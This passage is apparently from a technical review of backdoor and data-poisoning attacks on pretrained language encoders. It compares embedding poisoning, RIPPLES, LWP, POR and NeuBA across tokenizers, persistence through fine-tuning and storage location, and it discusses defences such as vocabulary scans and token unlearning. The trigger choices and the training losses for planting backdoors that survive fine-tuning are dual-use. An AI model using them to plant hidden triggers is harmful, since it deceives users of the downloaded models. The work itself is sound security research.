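All three studies drew their rare words from the same list: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Kurita and colleagues chose these words because each occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books often used for pre-training. Words this rare may not have their own tokens, and none of the papers states how any tokenizer divides them.

The published vocabularies would show whether each model splits the five words or keeps them whole. Hugging Face's *roberta-base* repository, for example, includes RoBERTa's full vocabulary. The uncased versions of BERT and DistilBERT use the same WordPiece vocabulary, so five look-ups would cover both. RoBERTa's byte-level BPE would need ten, because each word has to be tried with and without a leading space. Without these results, it is a guess both that the words split in RoBERTa and that they stay whole in BERT.

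The BERT results suggest that the rows Yang and colleagues edited belonged to tokens that appeared in the triggers but almost never in ordinary text. These tokens could have been either rare whole words or uncommon word pieces.

### Why the RIPPLES results are only weak evidence

RIPPLES also replaces the embedding rows of trigger words, and Lyu and colleagues ran it on RoBERTa. They poisoned 1% of the training data, and clean accuracy (CACC) was lower on RoBERTa than on the other two encoders in every setting. The last column shows RoBERTa's CACC under ordinary data poisoning with a rare word.

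| Task and labels | BERT, RIPPLES | DistilBERT, RIPPLES | RoBERTa, RIPPLES | RoBERTa, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, dirty | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.719 | 0.931 |
| SST-2, clean | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.934 |
| HSOL, clean | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.951 |
| AG News, clean | 0.932 | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.944 |

This would be expected if RoBERTa's trigger rows were also used for ordinary words. Replacing such a row with an average of the embeddings of "great" and "excellent" would distort many sentences without a trigger. But RIPPLES also retrains the rest of the model, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the embedding table. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RIPPLES lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 93.40% to 88.69%, although EP with triggers from the same list did BERT almost no harm.

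RoBERTa's errors on SST-2 also fit the shared-row explanation less well than its overall drop in accuracy does. The two classes are about equally common in the test set, so a CACC of 0.719 means that their error rates add up to about 0.562. A sentence that receives the target label without the trigger should still receive it with the trigger, so the ASR of 0.394 implies that at most 39.4% of sentences outside the target class were mislabelled without the trigger. The error rate within the target class was therefore at least 16.8%, compared with about 7% for RoBERTa overall under data poisoning. A row made from words that indicate the target class should push predictions towards that class, but many of the errors were target-class sentences that received the other label.

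A shared row could still cause such errors if the replacement erased the meaning of a common piece. Unstable training could cause them too. Lyu and colleagues averaged three runs, and if one had collapsed to an accuracy of 0.50 while the others reached 0.93, the average would have been 0.79, close to the 0.801 for clean labels. Low values on all three tasks make a single unlucky run less likely, but Lyu and colleagues used the same three seeds for every task, so the same seed could have caused a collapse on each one. The accuracy of each run would help to distinguish these explanations.

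Kurita and colleagues' results on XLNet suggest that embedding replacement can work when the tokenizer makes a leading space part of the token, as XLNet's and RoBERTa's do. In the harsher of two fine-tuning settings, penalised training without replaced rows gave an ASR of 10.5% to 15.1%, no better than the 12.9% of an unpoisoned model. With replaced rows, ASR rose to between 28.3% and 40.2%, and CACC was no lower than the unpoisoned model's. The replacement must therefore have changed rows that XLNet used for the triggers.

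### EP did run on GPT-2

GPT-2 is the main difficulty for the tokenizer explanation. RoBERTa's tokenizer uses GPT-2's vocabulary and merge rules, with different token IDs and a few extra special tokens, so both models tokenize "cf" the same way.

These are the ASRs that Lyu and colleagues reported for EP:

| Task | Labels | Poison rate | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Clean | 1% | 0.885 | 0.538 | 0.481 |
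| HSOL | Clean | 1% | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.373 |
| AG News | Clean | 1% | 0.920 | 0.899 | 0.138 |
| SST-2 | Clean | 90% | 0.995 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
| SST-2 | Dirty | 90% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The last row of the table makes both tokenizer problems very unlikely for GPT-2. If the edit had missed the trigger's embedding row, the ASR could not have reached 0.999, however many poisoned examples were used. If ordinary words had shared that embedding row, CACC would have fallen, but it was 0.912, about as high as in any of GPT-2's other runs on SST-2.

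GPT-2's low scores at 1% therefore probably reflect how little the row had learned. In EP, the poison rate affects only the number of examples used to train the row. With clean labels, raising the rate from 1% to 90% increased the ASR on SST-2 from 0.481 to 0.844, and switching to dirty labels increased it to 0.999. Clean labels slow the learning because the classifier already assigns most of the poisoned examples to the target class, so the loss and its gradient are small. BERT had the same problem to a lesser degree. At 1%, EP needed between one and two epochs to reach an ASR of 0.90 on SST-2 with dirty labels, but about 26 with clean labels.

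Even so, EP did much better on BERT than ordinary clean-label data poisoning with a rare word, which had an ASR of 0.218 on SST-2 and 0.124 on HSOL. Data poisoning can change the whole model, so the model can fit the poisoned examples by getting slightly better at recognising praise or abuse, whereas EP can reduce the remaining loss only by changing the trigger's row. On GPT-2, EP had a clear advantage only on HSOL, and on AG News it did far worse than data poisoning, with an ASR of 0.138 against 0.672. The attention-enhancing loss raised GPT-2's three scores at 1% to 0.697, 0.555 and 0.374, still well below BERT's scores without it.

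If the same code ran on both models, it should have found the right rows in RoBERTa too. That leaves several other explanations.

- RoBERTa may have failed no worse than GPT-2 did. An ASR of 0.138 could also be described as not performing normally, and without RoBERTa's scores nobody can compare the two.
- The software may have handled the models differently, for example by looking up the trigger with a leading space in one and without it in the other. The cause would then involve the tokenizer, but it would be a fault in the implementation rather than a property of RoBERTa.
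- RoBERTa's fixed weights may respond less to a change in one row. Each encoder adds a token's row to a vector for its position and then rescales the sum. If the trigger's row is short compared with the position vector, changing its direction while keeping its length will have little effect. Measuring these lengths in BERT and RoBERTa would show whether this is plausible.

### An experiment that would decide

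To separate these explanations, an experimenter would keep one fine-tuned RoBERTa fixed and vary only whether the trigger has its own row in the embedding table. They would compare two rare strings, one that is a single token when it follows a space and one that the tokenizer splits. Both would go in the middle of the sentence, so that they always had a leading space.

| Edit | If EP fails because of the tokenizer | If RoBERTa's weights resist the edit |
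|---|---|---|
| The row of a one-token trigger | High ASR, CACC unchanged | Low ASR |
| The same word's row without the leading space | ASR at the clean model's level | ASR at the clean model's level |
| One piece of a split trigger | Lower ASR, or lower CACC | Low ASR |
| Every piece of a split trigger | High ASR, with lower CACC if the pieces are common | Low ASR, possibly with lower CACC |

The one-token trigger is the most informative test. If EP works with it but fails on split triggers, the tokenizer is the cause, and editing the row for every piece of a split trigger would show whether the problem is splitting itself or editing only one row per trigger. If EP fails even with a one-token trigger and the correct row, something other than the tokenizer is the cause.

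The experimenter can check much of this before any training. They can print the tokens of a triggered sentence and confirm that the edited row is among them. They can also count how many clean test sentences contain the same token, which limits how far the edit can lower accuracy. For example, if the token occurs in 10% of the sentences in a balanced test set and the edit makes the model assign the target label to all of them, CACC falls by at most about 5 points, because half of those sentences already belong to the target class.

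The experiment should include BERT to check that the code works, and GPT-2 because it splits words into the same tokens as RoBERTa. All three models need the same number of poisoned examples with dirty labels. Clean labels would bring back the slow learning that makes the GPT-2 results hard to interpret.

### Triggers that depend on the tokenizer

Some triggers work differently in the two kinds of tokenizer even when the attacker edits no embedding rows. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a code, contains many characters that look alike, such as the Latin "e" and its Cyrillic counterpart. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced letters with look-alikes so that a person would see the same text but the tokenizer would produce the unknown token, "[UNK]". The model then learned to associate that token with the attacker's output.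 In toxic-comment detection, the attack had an ASR of at least 97% when 3% of the training data contained the trigger.

BERT's WordPiece tokenizer replaces a whole word with "[UNK]" if it can't build the word from its vocabulary. All such words use the same embedding row, which is the most extreme case of row sharing. Different look-alike characters can therefore trigger the same backdoor, but so can a harmless word containing a symbol that the vocabulary lacks. The effect depends on the character, because a look-alike that is in the vocabulary produces an ordinary token instead of "[UNK]".

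Byte-level BPE has no such token. The GPT-2 tokenizer in the Texar library encodes the Latin "e" as one byte and its Cyrillic look-alike as two, so RoBERTa and GPT-2 receive unusual but specific tokens, and different look-alikes produce different sequences. A model could still learn one of these sequences as a trigger, but the backdoor would not automatically extend to the others.

Poisoned training data can also depend on the tokenizer. In *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025), poisons built for RoBERTa's tokenizer had an ASR of 93.5% on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT. An ordinary rare word such as "cf" depends less on the tokenizer, since it can become a trigger in either model if the victim trains on it.

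### Scanning the vocabulary

Yang and colleagues proposed a simple check for anyone who downloads a classifier. The user inserts the rare words in the vocabulary into a small set of clean sentences, one word at a time, and records how the predictions change. A trigger stands out because it makes the model give nearly every sentence the same label. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and 100 test sentences, the scan takes about 3 million predictions, which is manageable for a model of this size.

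Kurita and colleagues had tried a similar scan in 2020. They measured how often each word flipped the label and plotted this against the word's frequency. A common word such as "excellent" may flip some negative reviews because it expresses praise, but a rare string with no sentiment that flips nearly all of them is suspicious. On the sentiment and toxicity tasks, the triggers formed a separate cluster of rare words with very high flip rates. On the spam task they were harder to pick out, because the attack had succeeded on only 57.8% of emails.

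The scan suits EP on BERT particularly well because the whole backdoor is in one row, and the scan tests every row that could hold it. With RoBERTa or GPT-2, the user should insert vocabulary entries directly rather than type words into the text, because a typed word may appear only in the form with a leading space, which leaves the other row untested. Short test sentences are also better. Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 trigger words into each email, and the emails averaged 328 words, so a single insertion into a long text might not reveal a backdoor.

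A victim who has a trusted copy of the original model can test for EP more directly. Kurita and colleagues recommended comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if any part of it changes. A mismatch would expose a tampered copy of a standard model even if only one row differed. The comparison cannot help with a model that someone claims to have fine-tuned, because its file is supposed to differ from the original.

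A scan that tests vocabulary entries one at a time can miss a trigger that spans several tokens. If the backdoor requires two particular tokens together, neither has to change the label alone, and testing every pair in RoBERTa's vocabulary would mean about 2.5 billion combinations for each test sentence. Kurita and colleagues acknowledged that triggers made of several words would need better defences. A single word that the tokenizer splits into pieces poses the same problem. The scan will find the trigger if one edited piece is enough to flip most sentences, but if each piece contributes only part of the effect, they may all look like ordinary words that slightly favour one label. Scanning a list of rare words as well as the vocabulary entries would catch split triggers that are on the list, but not a string that the attacker made up.

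## Attacks on deeper weights and output representations

Embedding Poisoning survives fine-tuning because the victim's data rarely contains the trigger's token. A backdoor in the transformer layers is harder to preserve, since fine-tuning updates those layers on every example. Three attacks from 2021 address this problem. Layerwise weight poisoning (LWP) trains the early layers to react to the trigger, because fine-tuning changes them least. NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack) and POR (predefined output representation) train the model to produce a fixed output vector whenever the trigger appears, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's task.

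### How fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data neither reinforces a backdoor nor directly penalises it, but the layers change to fit the new task, which can break the link between trigger and label. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill in this way when they learn a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) argued that ordinary poisoning puts the backdoor where fine-tuning is most likely to damage it. The attacker computes the loss from the last layer's output, so the poisoning mainly affects the later layers, which fine-tuning also changes most. The usual explanation is that early layers hold general information about language that most tasks can reuse, while later layers have to adapt to each task.

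Their own evidence for this is indirect. They made two versions of the same sentence, one with the trigger "cf" and one with the meaningless string "nm", and measured the distance between the two sets of vectors at several layers. In a fine-tuned BERT with a RIPPLe backdoor (RIPPLES without the replaced embedding rows), the trigger had little effect on the classification token in the early layers. This suggests that the backdoor was in the later layers, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning had changed any layer's weights. Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning would measure that directly.

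### Layerwise weight poisoning

LWP applies the classifier to the output of every layer, not just the last, and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\left[\mathcal{L}_{P}\big(F(\hat{h}_i),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(F(h_i),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the classification token's vector after layer $i$ for a clean text, $\hat{h}_i$ is the corresponding vector for a triggered text, and $F$ is a classifier that all the layers share. (The published equation swaps the two vectors, evidently by mistake.) To reduce the loss at an early layer, the model has to get information about the trigger into the classification token's vector by that layer.

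Li and colleagues tested LWP only on BERT. They planted the backdoor at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, then fine-tuned the model on clean data for three epochs, at $1\times10^{-4}$ for film reviews and $5\times10^{-5}$ for spam detection. The table lists the ASR after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | No attack | Rare-word training | RIPPLe | LWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
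| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

LWP had the highest attack success rate in seven of the eight rows, though all three attacks failed on Enron when the attacker's data was Lingspam. LWP also lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 92.5% to 89.5%, slightly more than the other two attacks did.

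The large gaps on film reviews depend on the learning rate. Li and colleagues give the normal range for BERT as $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, and at the bottom of that range all three backdoors survived on SST-2. The two older ones did not fall below 50% until the rate reached $7\times10^{-5}$. The film-review results therefore apply to victims who train at an unusually high learning rate.

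Li and colleagues took a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned LWP model and found that the trigger still worked in the early layers and weakened only in the top few. Fine-tuning apparently left much of the backdoor in place but reduced its effect on the output.

### Tying a trigger to an output vector

LWP still needs labelled data from the victim's task or a similar one, whereas NeuBA and POR need only unlabelled text. They work because the classifier's only input is the model's output vector. If a trigger always produces the same vector $v_t$, every triggered text gets the same scores $Wv_t+b$ and therefore the same label.

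The attacker can't choose that label in advance, because the victim's classifier starts from random values and $W$ and $b$ depend on the fine-tuning. Both attacks therefore plant several triggers with very different vectors, so that each label is likely to have at least one trigger.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) introduced POR in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* and built its vectors from the values 1 and −1. With two classes, reversing a vector's signs also reverses the preferred label unless the bias $b$ is too large. For tasks with more classes, they tried eight triggers with different combinations of signs. On average, the triggers reached 95% of the four AG News labels and 67.8% of the nine labels in a YouTube dataset.

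To keep the model normal on clean text, they trained it beside a frozen copy of the original. If $T_i$ is the model's output at position $i$, $T'_i$ is the copy's, and position 0 is the classification token, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\sum_i \mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{triggered}}=\mathrm{MSE}(T_0,v_t)+\sum_{i\neq 0}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The trigger may change only the classification token's output, and every other output has to match the copy's.

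NeuBA (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*) gives triggered text the same kind of target but doesn't use a frozen copy. It preserves normal behaviour by continuing the model's original pre-training task on clean text.

### What the original tests found

Shen and colleagues measured POR by the average number of trigger insertions needed to change the label, rather than by ASR. They planted five rare words often used as triggers in separate BERT models and fine-tuned each model on up to 8,000 clean examples per task. POR needed an average of 1.00 insertions on SST-2, 1.30 on Amazon reviews and 1.53 on IMDB, compared with 1.00, 2.35 and 4.03 for RIPPLES. It needed more for spam, averaging 5.02 on Enron and 6.17 on the much longer Lingspam emails.

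They also planted two triggers in other models and fine-tuned them on Amazon reviews:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Insertions of "cf" | Insertions of "uw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 94.70% | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| BART | 95.85% | 1.03 | 1.99 |
| RoBERTa | 94.80% | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| DeBERTa | 95.75% | 2.65 | 2.19 |
| ALBERT | 93.50% | 1.75 | 1.08 |

An average of 1.00 means that one insertion always worked. RoBERTa's average of 1.62 is harder to convert into an ASR. At least 38% of the texts must have changed after one insertion, because the rest needed at least two. The true share could be much higher if a few texts that needed many insertions raised the average. For "uw", the average of 3.13 sets no useful minimum.

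NeuBA worked about equally well on BERT and RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both on SST-2, Enron and OLID (a set of offensive tweets) and measured the ASR for each of the two labels. The lowest of each model's six results was 91.9% for BERT and 96.7% for RoBERTa. Clean performance stayed within half a point of an unpoisoned model's.

Those NeuBA figures come from the most successful of six triggers for each label. When Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model its makers had uploaded to Hugging Face, the best trigger had an ASR of 98.7%, but the average over all six was 31.0%. POR averaged 78.3% with the same triggers. Both papers' results for NeuBA can therefore be correct, since an attacker needs only one working trigger per label.

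Shen and colleagues removed the POR backdoor by fine-tuning on enough clean data. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 Amazon reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Training for 25 epochs weakened the triggers at first, but then their strength levelled off. If that test used the default 8,000 examples, the model processed 200,000 in total, so new examples seem to matter more than repeated ones.

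The two papers report different results for common trigger words. Zhang and colleagues found much lower ASRs for triggers that also occurred in the fine-tuning data, below 20% on Enron. But in Shen and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews, "the" was still an effective trigger after appearing about 40,000 times, whereas "bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" needed 8.4. Fine-tuning on reviews has to adjust how the model uses "bad" and "great", so a word's importance to the task may matter more than its frequency.

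### Newer tests of persistence

In *Patronus* (December 2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on nine tasks without any defence. POR backdoors usually survived, while the survival of NeuBA backdoors varied widely. POR-1 and POR-2 are two ways of choosing the output vectors. All figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Task | Clean BERT | NeuBA | POR-1 | POR-2 |
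|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.02 | 75.92 | 100.00 | 99.55 |
| IMDB | 9.25 | 11.15 | 99.53 | 99.67 |
| OLID | 30.90 | 87.89 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Twitter | 7.36 | 26.85 | 98.28 | 99.65 |
| Enron | 0.39 | 31.46 | 58.55 | 35.37 |
| Lingspam | 4.12 | 40.88 | 98.45 | 98.11 |
| SST-5 | 25.29 | 74.46 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| AG News | 5.62 | 34.75 | 78.02 | 91.39 |
| Yelp | 12.13 | 23.80 | 80.07 | 95.43 |

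Both versions of POR averaged about 90%, compared with 45% for NeuBA and 11% for the clean model. NeuBA barely beat the clean model on IMDB. Its 31.46% on Enron was far below the 92.5% or more reported in the original NeuBA paper, perhaps partly because that paper counted only the best triggers.

This persistence test covered only BERT. For a separate test of their detector, Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors in other models. POR succeeded in all 40 attempts on RoBERTa and all 40 on DistilBERT, and NeuBA succeeded in 18 of 20 on RoBERTa and all 20 on DistilBERT. These attempts don't show how well the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

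Recent work on larger models has found that whether a backdoor survives later training depends on the data used. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the ASR of a sentiment backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 67% after training on mathematics and programming, but stayed at 100% when the training also included clean SST-2 examples. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds that how an attacker trains a backdoor can also affect whether it survives.

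### The three attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT

In October 2023, Lyu and colleagues published the only comparison of LWP, POR and NeuBA across BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but it measures something different from the original papers. Their attacker controlled the training for the final task and poisoned 1% of the examples, and no victim fine-tuned the model afterwards. A low score in this comparison therefore doesn't contradict evidence that the same attack survives fine-tuning. The clean-label setting doesn't apply to the original POR and NeuBA attacks, because they used unlabelled text.

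These are the clean-label ASRs on SST-2, without and then with the attention-enhancing loss:

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWP | 0.601 → 0.945 | 0.276 → 0.346 | 0.819 → 1.000 |
| POR | 0.195 → 1.000 | 0.156 → 0.414 | 0.152 → 0.996 |
| NeuBA | 0.221 → 1.000 | 0.128 → 0.997 | 0.182 → 0.955 |

Without the loss, POR and NeuBA did no better than ordinary data poisoning with a rare word, which had an ASR within 0.05 of theirs on every encoder. LWP did much better on BERT and DistilBERT. This may be because a review's sentiment is hard to predict from an early layer, so the trigger is useful there even when the label is correct. That explanation is at best incomplete, because LWP had no such advantage on HSOL or AG News.

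RoBERTa does not generally resist attacks on its deeper weights, despite its low LWP and POR scores. NeuBA, which also trains those weights and has nearly the same goal as POR, scored 0.997 on RoBERTa. With dirty labels, LWP and POR reached 0.978 and 0.938 on the same model.

The gap between POR and NeuBA may come from their triggers. Lyu and colleagues used mathematical symbols for NeuBA and words, names and short strings for POR. A symbol such as "⊗" is very unlikely to appear in a film review, so it may have been easier for RoBERTa to distinguish from the rest of the text. Running both attacks with the same triggers would test this.

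RoBERTa's clean accuracy with POR and the attention loss was only 0.804, so a failed training run may have lowered the POR score, as may also have happened with RIPPLES. That can't be the whole explanation, because POR with the loss also scored only 0.635 on HSOL and 0.857 on AG News with RoBERTa. Clean accuracy was normal on both datasets, and BERT and DistilBERT scored at least 0.972.

LWP is not consistently weak on RoBERTa. On AG News without the loss, RoBERTa scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 for BERT and 0.718 for DistilBERT. RoBERTa's low score on SST-2 may have the same cause as its low scores on that dataset under ordinary clean-label poisoning.

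DistilBERT's high LWP scores raise the possibility that a shallower model is easier to attack through its early layers. A signal from the first layer passes through five more layers in DistilBERT and eleven in BERT, so DistilBERT has fewer layers that can weaken the signal before it reaches the classifier. Across three tasks, each tested with and without the attention loss, DistilBERT scored higher than BERT in five of the six LWP comparisons, all except AG News without the attention loss.

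However, nobody has isolated the effect of depth. DistilBERT is distilled as well as shallower than BERT, and LWP sums its loss over six layers in DistilBERT and twelve in BERT, which changes how much each layer counts. A fairer test would apply the layerwise loss to the same number of early layers in BERT and in a six-layer version trained without a teacher.

None of these studies measured how much of each backdoor survives fine-tuning in all three encoders. An experiment could test this by planting the same triggers in each model, recording the ASR, fine-tuning on the same clean data at several learning rates and measuring the ASR again. A low ASR before fine-tuning would mean that the backdoor had not been planted successfully, and a large drop afterwards would mean that fine-tuning had weakened it.

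## Finding where the backdoor is stored

Embedding Poisoning (EP) stores its whole backdoor in one embedding row, so the location is already known. Most other attacks train many parameters at once, and the backdoor could end up in any of them. Researchers have tried to locate backdoors in four main ways, each of which tests something different.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a clear result shows | What it leaves open |
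|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | Combines parts of a backdoored model with parts of a clean one | Which part's altered weights produce the backdoor | Which weights within that part matter |
| Measuring attention | Records how much weight each head gives the trigger | Which heads could be moving information from the trigger | Whether that information changes the output |
| Ablation | Disables one component of a finished model | That the backdoor depends on the component | Whether the attack changed that component at all |
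| Freezing | Keeps one component fixed during poisoned training | Whether a backdoor can form without changing it | Where the backdoor forms when everything can change |

### Swapping the embeddings and the encoder

BERT divides neatly into its embedding table and the twelve layers above it, the encoder. Shen and colleagues, who introduced the POR attack, took a BERT model with nine POR triggers and a clean BERT, and exchanged their embedding tables. This gave them two hybrids. They ran 200 clean texts and 200 triggered texts through all four models and compared the output vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. These are the results for triggered text:

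| Embedding table | Encoder | Similarity to the backdoored model | Similarity to the clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Clean | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| Clean | Backdoored | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The backdoored encoder produced the attacker's vector even with clean embeddings, and the clean encoder produced an ordinary vector even with backdoored ones. Any changes POR made to the embedding table were therefore neither necessary for the backdoor nor enough to cause it. On clean text every similarity was at least 0.97, so swapping the embeddings did little damage by itself.

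In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) ran the same swap on a different attack. They trained BERT to reverse the sign of its sentence embedding, a single vector that represents the meaning of a whole sentence, whenever the trigger appeared. With 200 triggered sentences, the hybrid with the backdoored encoder behaved like the fully backdoored model, and the other hybrid behaved like the clean one. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions in a way meant to keep neighbours together. The plot shows two separate clusters but doesn't reliably measure how far apart they are.

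Neither swap experiment measured ASR, which matters little for POR because it controls the label through the output vector. The encoder's size is a bigger limitation. It holds about 85 million of BERT's 110 million parameters, so ruling out the embedding table still leaves most of the model to search. Both attacks also train the model towards a chosen output vector, and ordinary data poisoning might distribute the backdoor differently between the embedding table and the encoder.

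These backdoors still rely on the embedding table, because an encoder can recognise "cf" only if the row for "cf" differs from other rows. The original row serves this purpose as well as an altered one, so the swap shows only that the attack did not need to change the row.

### Training only the embeddings

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, January 2025) seems to contradict the swap results. They poisoned 10% of SST-2 with each of the four standard triggers. For each trigger, they trained BERT twice, once updating every parameter and once updating only the word embeddings, and measured how far each embedding row moved. The row for a rare-word trigger moved almost 0.1 further than ordinary rows when only the embeddings were updated, but only 0.01 further when every parameter was updated.

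Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the trigger's rows contain most of the backdoor. But with the encoder frozen, the backdoor had nowhere else to form. The much smaller difference in ordinary training fits the swapping results better, since it suggests that the encoder does most of the learning when it is free to. (Distance is only a rough guide, because a small move in the right direction can have a large effect.)

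Embedding-only training is better at identifying the trigger. The trigger's frequency alone does not explain how far its embedding rows move. When Jiang and colleagues inserted triggers into 10% of the examples without changing any labels, the rows moved much less than when the trigger came with the target label.

Their defence, Backdoor Token Unlearning, relies on this. It trains only the embeddings in three rounds and flags the rows that change most. In each flagged row, it then replaces the values that changed most with those of the padding token, which carries no meaning, and briefly fine-tunes the model on clean data. On SST-2, this cut BERT's ASR from 100% to 6.0% when the trigger was a rare word and to 5.5% when it was a fixed sentence, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

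The most useful evidence about storage comes from a comparison of simpler ways to treat the flagged rows. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment | ASR, fixed sentence | CACC, fixed sentence | ASR, syntax | CACC, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 91.03 | 86.89 | 90.48 |
| Restore the rows of the clean pre-trained model | 99.88 | 90.87 | 43.56 | 90.59 |
| Add random noise | 13.82 | 88.86 | 26.00 | 90.01 |
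| Replace with the padding row | 4.91 | 90.24 | 29.71 | 89.70 |

Restoring the clean rows, which is a partial swap, had almost no effect for the fixed sentence. As with POR, the backdoor therefore didn't depend on changes to those rows. Using padding rows instead worked because it made the trigger's words unrecognisable, much like deleting them from the input. The encoder contains the learned response but uses the rows to detect the trigger, which resolves most of the apparent conflict.

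The syntax trigger is different, since restoring clean rows halved its ASR. Its flagged tokens probably include conjunctions such as "when" and "if", which Jiang and colleagues often found in the poisoned sentences. The altered rows seem to have contributed to this backdoor, but ASR may also have fallen because the encoder had adapted to them and worked less well with the clean rows. The lowest syntax ASRs in the table are close to the 25% that an unpoisoned BERT gave in another study of the same trigger and dataset, so in those cases little of the backdoor may have remained.

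Jiang and colleagues give their threshold as 0.05 but also describe it as a percentage, so it is unclear whether each round flagged about 15 of BERT's 30,522 rows or about 1,500. If it was about 1,500, the defence would also change the rows of many ordinary words.

They also looked for the backdoor in BERT's first five layers by zeroing, one layer at a time, every parameter that poisoned training had changed by more than the layer's average. They concluded that changes outside the embeddings have no strong link to the backdoor, but the test cannot support this. With the rare word as the trigger, clean accuracy fell from 91% to between 51% and 68%, so zeroing had damaged the model as a whole. In layer 3, it left an ASR of 82% and an accuracy of 51%, as one would expect from a model that gives most inputs the target label. Zeroing a parameter removes its pre-trained value along with the attack's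 changes. Restoring that value would remove only the changes made since pre-training.

### Where the attention goes

In Lyu and colleagues' backdoored BERT, the top 1% of attention heads gave triggers an average weight of 0.890 and other tokens in the same texts only 0.077. The average trigger weight over all heads was 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.172, so most heads gave the trigger little weight. A clean BERT is a better baseline than the other tokens because its top heads also gave more weight to the trigger, perhaps because a meaningless string stands out.

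High attention shows where information can travel, but the location of the backdoor is a separate matter. In one head, the trigger at position $t$ adds this to the vector at position $i$:

$$A_{i,t}\,x_t W_V W_O$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ is the attention weight, $x_t$ is the trigger's vector as it enters the layer, $W_V$ turns that vector into a value, and $W_O$ is the head's share of the matrix that writes the result back. A weight of 0.890 gives only $A_{i,t}$. The head might copy something that has no effect on the label. Even if it copies something that does affect the label, the useful information in $x_t$ may come from the embedding row or an earlier layer, and a later MLP may turn it into a prediction.

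Every layer computes its keys from vectors that start as embedding rows. A BERT with an EP backdoor could therefore attend heavily to the trigger in layer 8 even though the attack changed no weights in that layer.

Low attention to a token can also mislead, because the backdoor may still need that token. Shen and colleagues examined one sentence, "I love the uw movie", in a BERT with a POR backdoor. The tokenizer splits "uw" into "u" and "##w". In layers 7 to 12, the classification token attended strongly to "u", but it gave "##w" little attention in most layers. The backdoor still needed "##w", since inserting "u" alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many copies they used. In the first three layers, "u" attended to "##w" and may have picked up its information there.

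Shen and colleagues concluded that their attack works mainly because it manipulates attention. They didn't test whether changing the attention in a finished model would disable the backdoor, so their attention maps support only the weaker claim that the trigger's information probably reaches the classification token in the later layers. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the trigger "cf", which received more attention from the classification token in the last four layers than under POR.

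#### Forcing attention in one layer

The attention-enhancing loss can force heads in a chosen layer to attend to the trigger, which allows a more active test. Lyu and colleagues tried this on BERT with the rare word, EP and a generated sentence, again with clean labels at a 1% poison rate on SST-2. The table gives the ASR.

| Attack | Without the loss | Worst single layer | Best single layer | All layers |
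|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.218 | 0.273 (layer 3) | 0.812 (layer 8) | 1.000 |
| EP | 0.885 | 0.154 (layers 2 and 3) | 0.772 (layer 9) | 0.995 |
| Generated sentence | 0.606 | 0.295 (layer 2) | 0.815 (layer 10) | 0.996 |

The best results came from layers 8 to 10, which is consistent with the attention that Shen and colleagues saw in the upper half of BERT. No single layer matched the effect of using all of them together.

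Forcing attention in a single layer often gave a lower ASR than training without the attention loss. This happened in all twelve layers for EP and in six of them for the generated sentence. EP can train only one row, so forcing attention in a particular layer may pull that row away from the direction that best changes the label. The scores also vary widely between neighbouring layers. For the generated sentence, they were 0.720, 0.370 and 0.664 in layers 5, 6 and 7, so small differences in rank between layers probably mean little.

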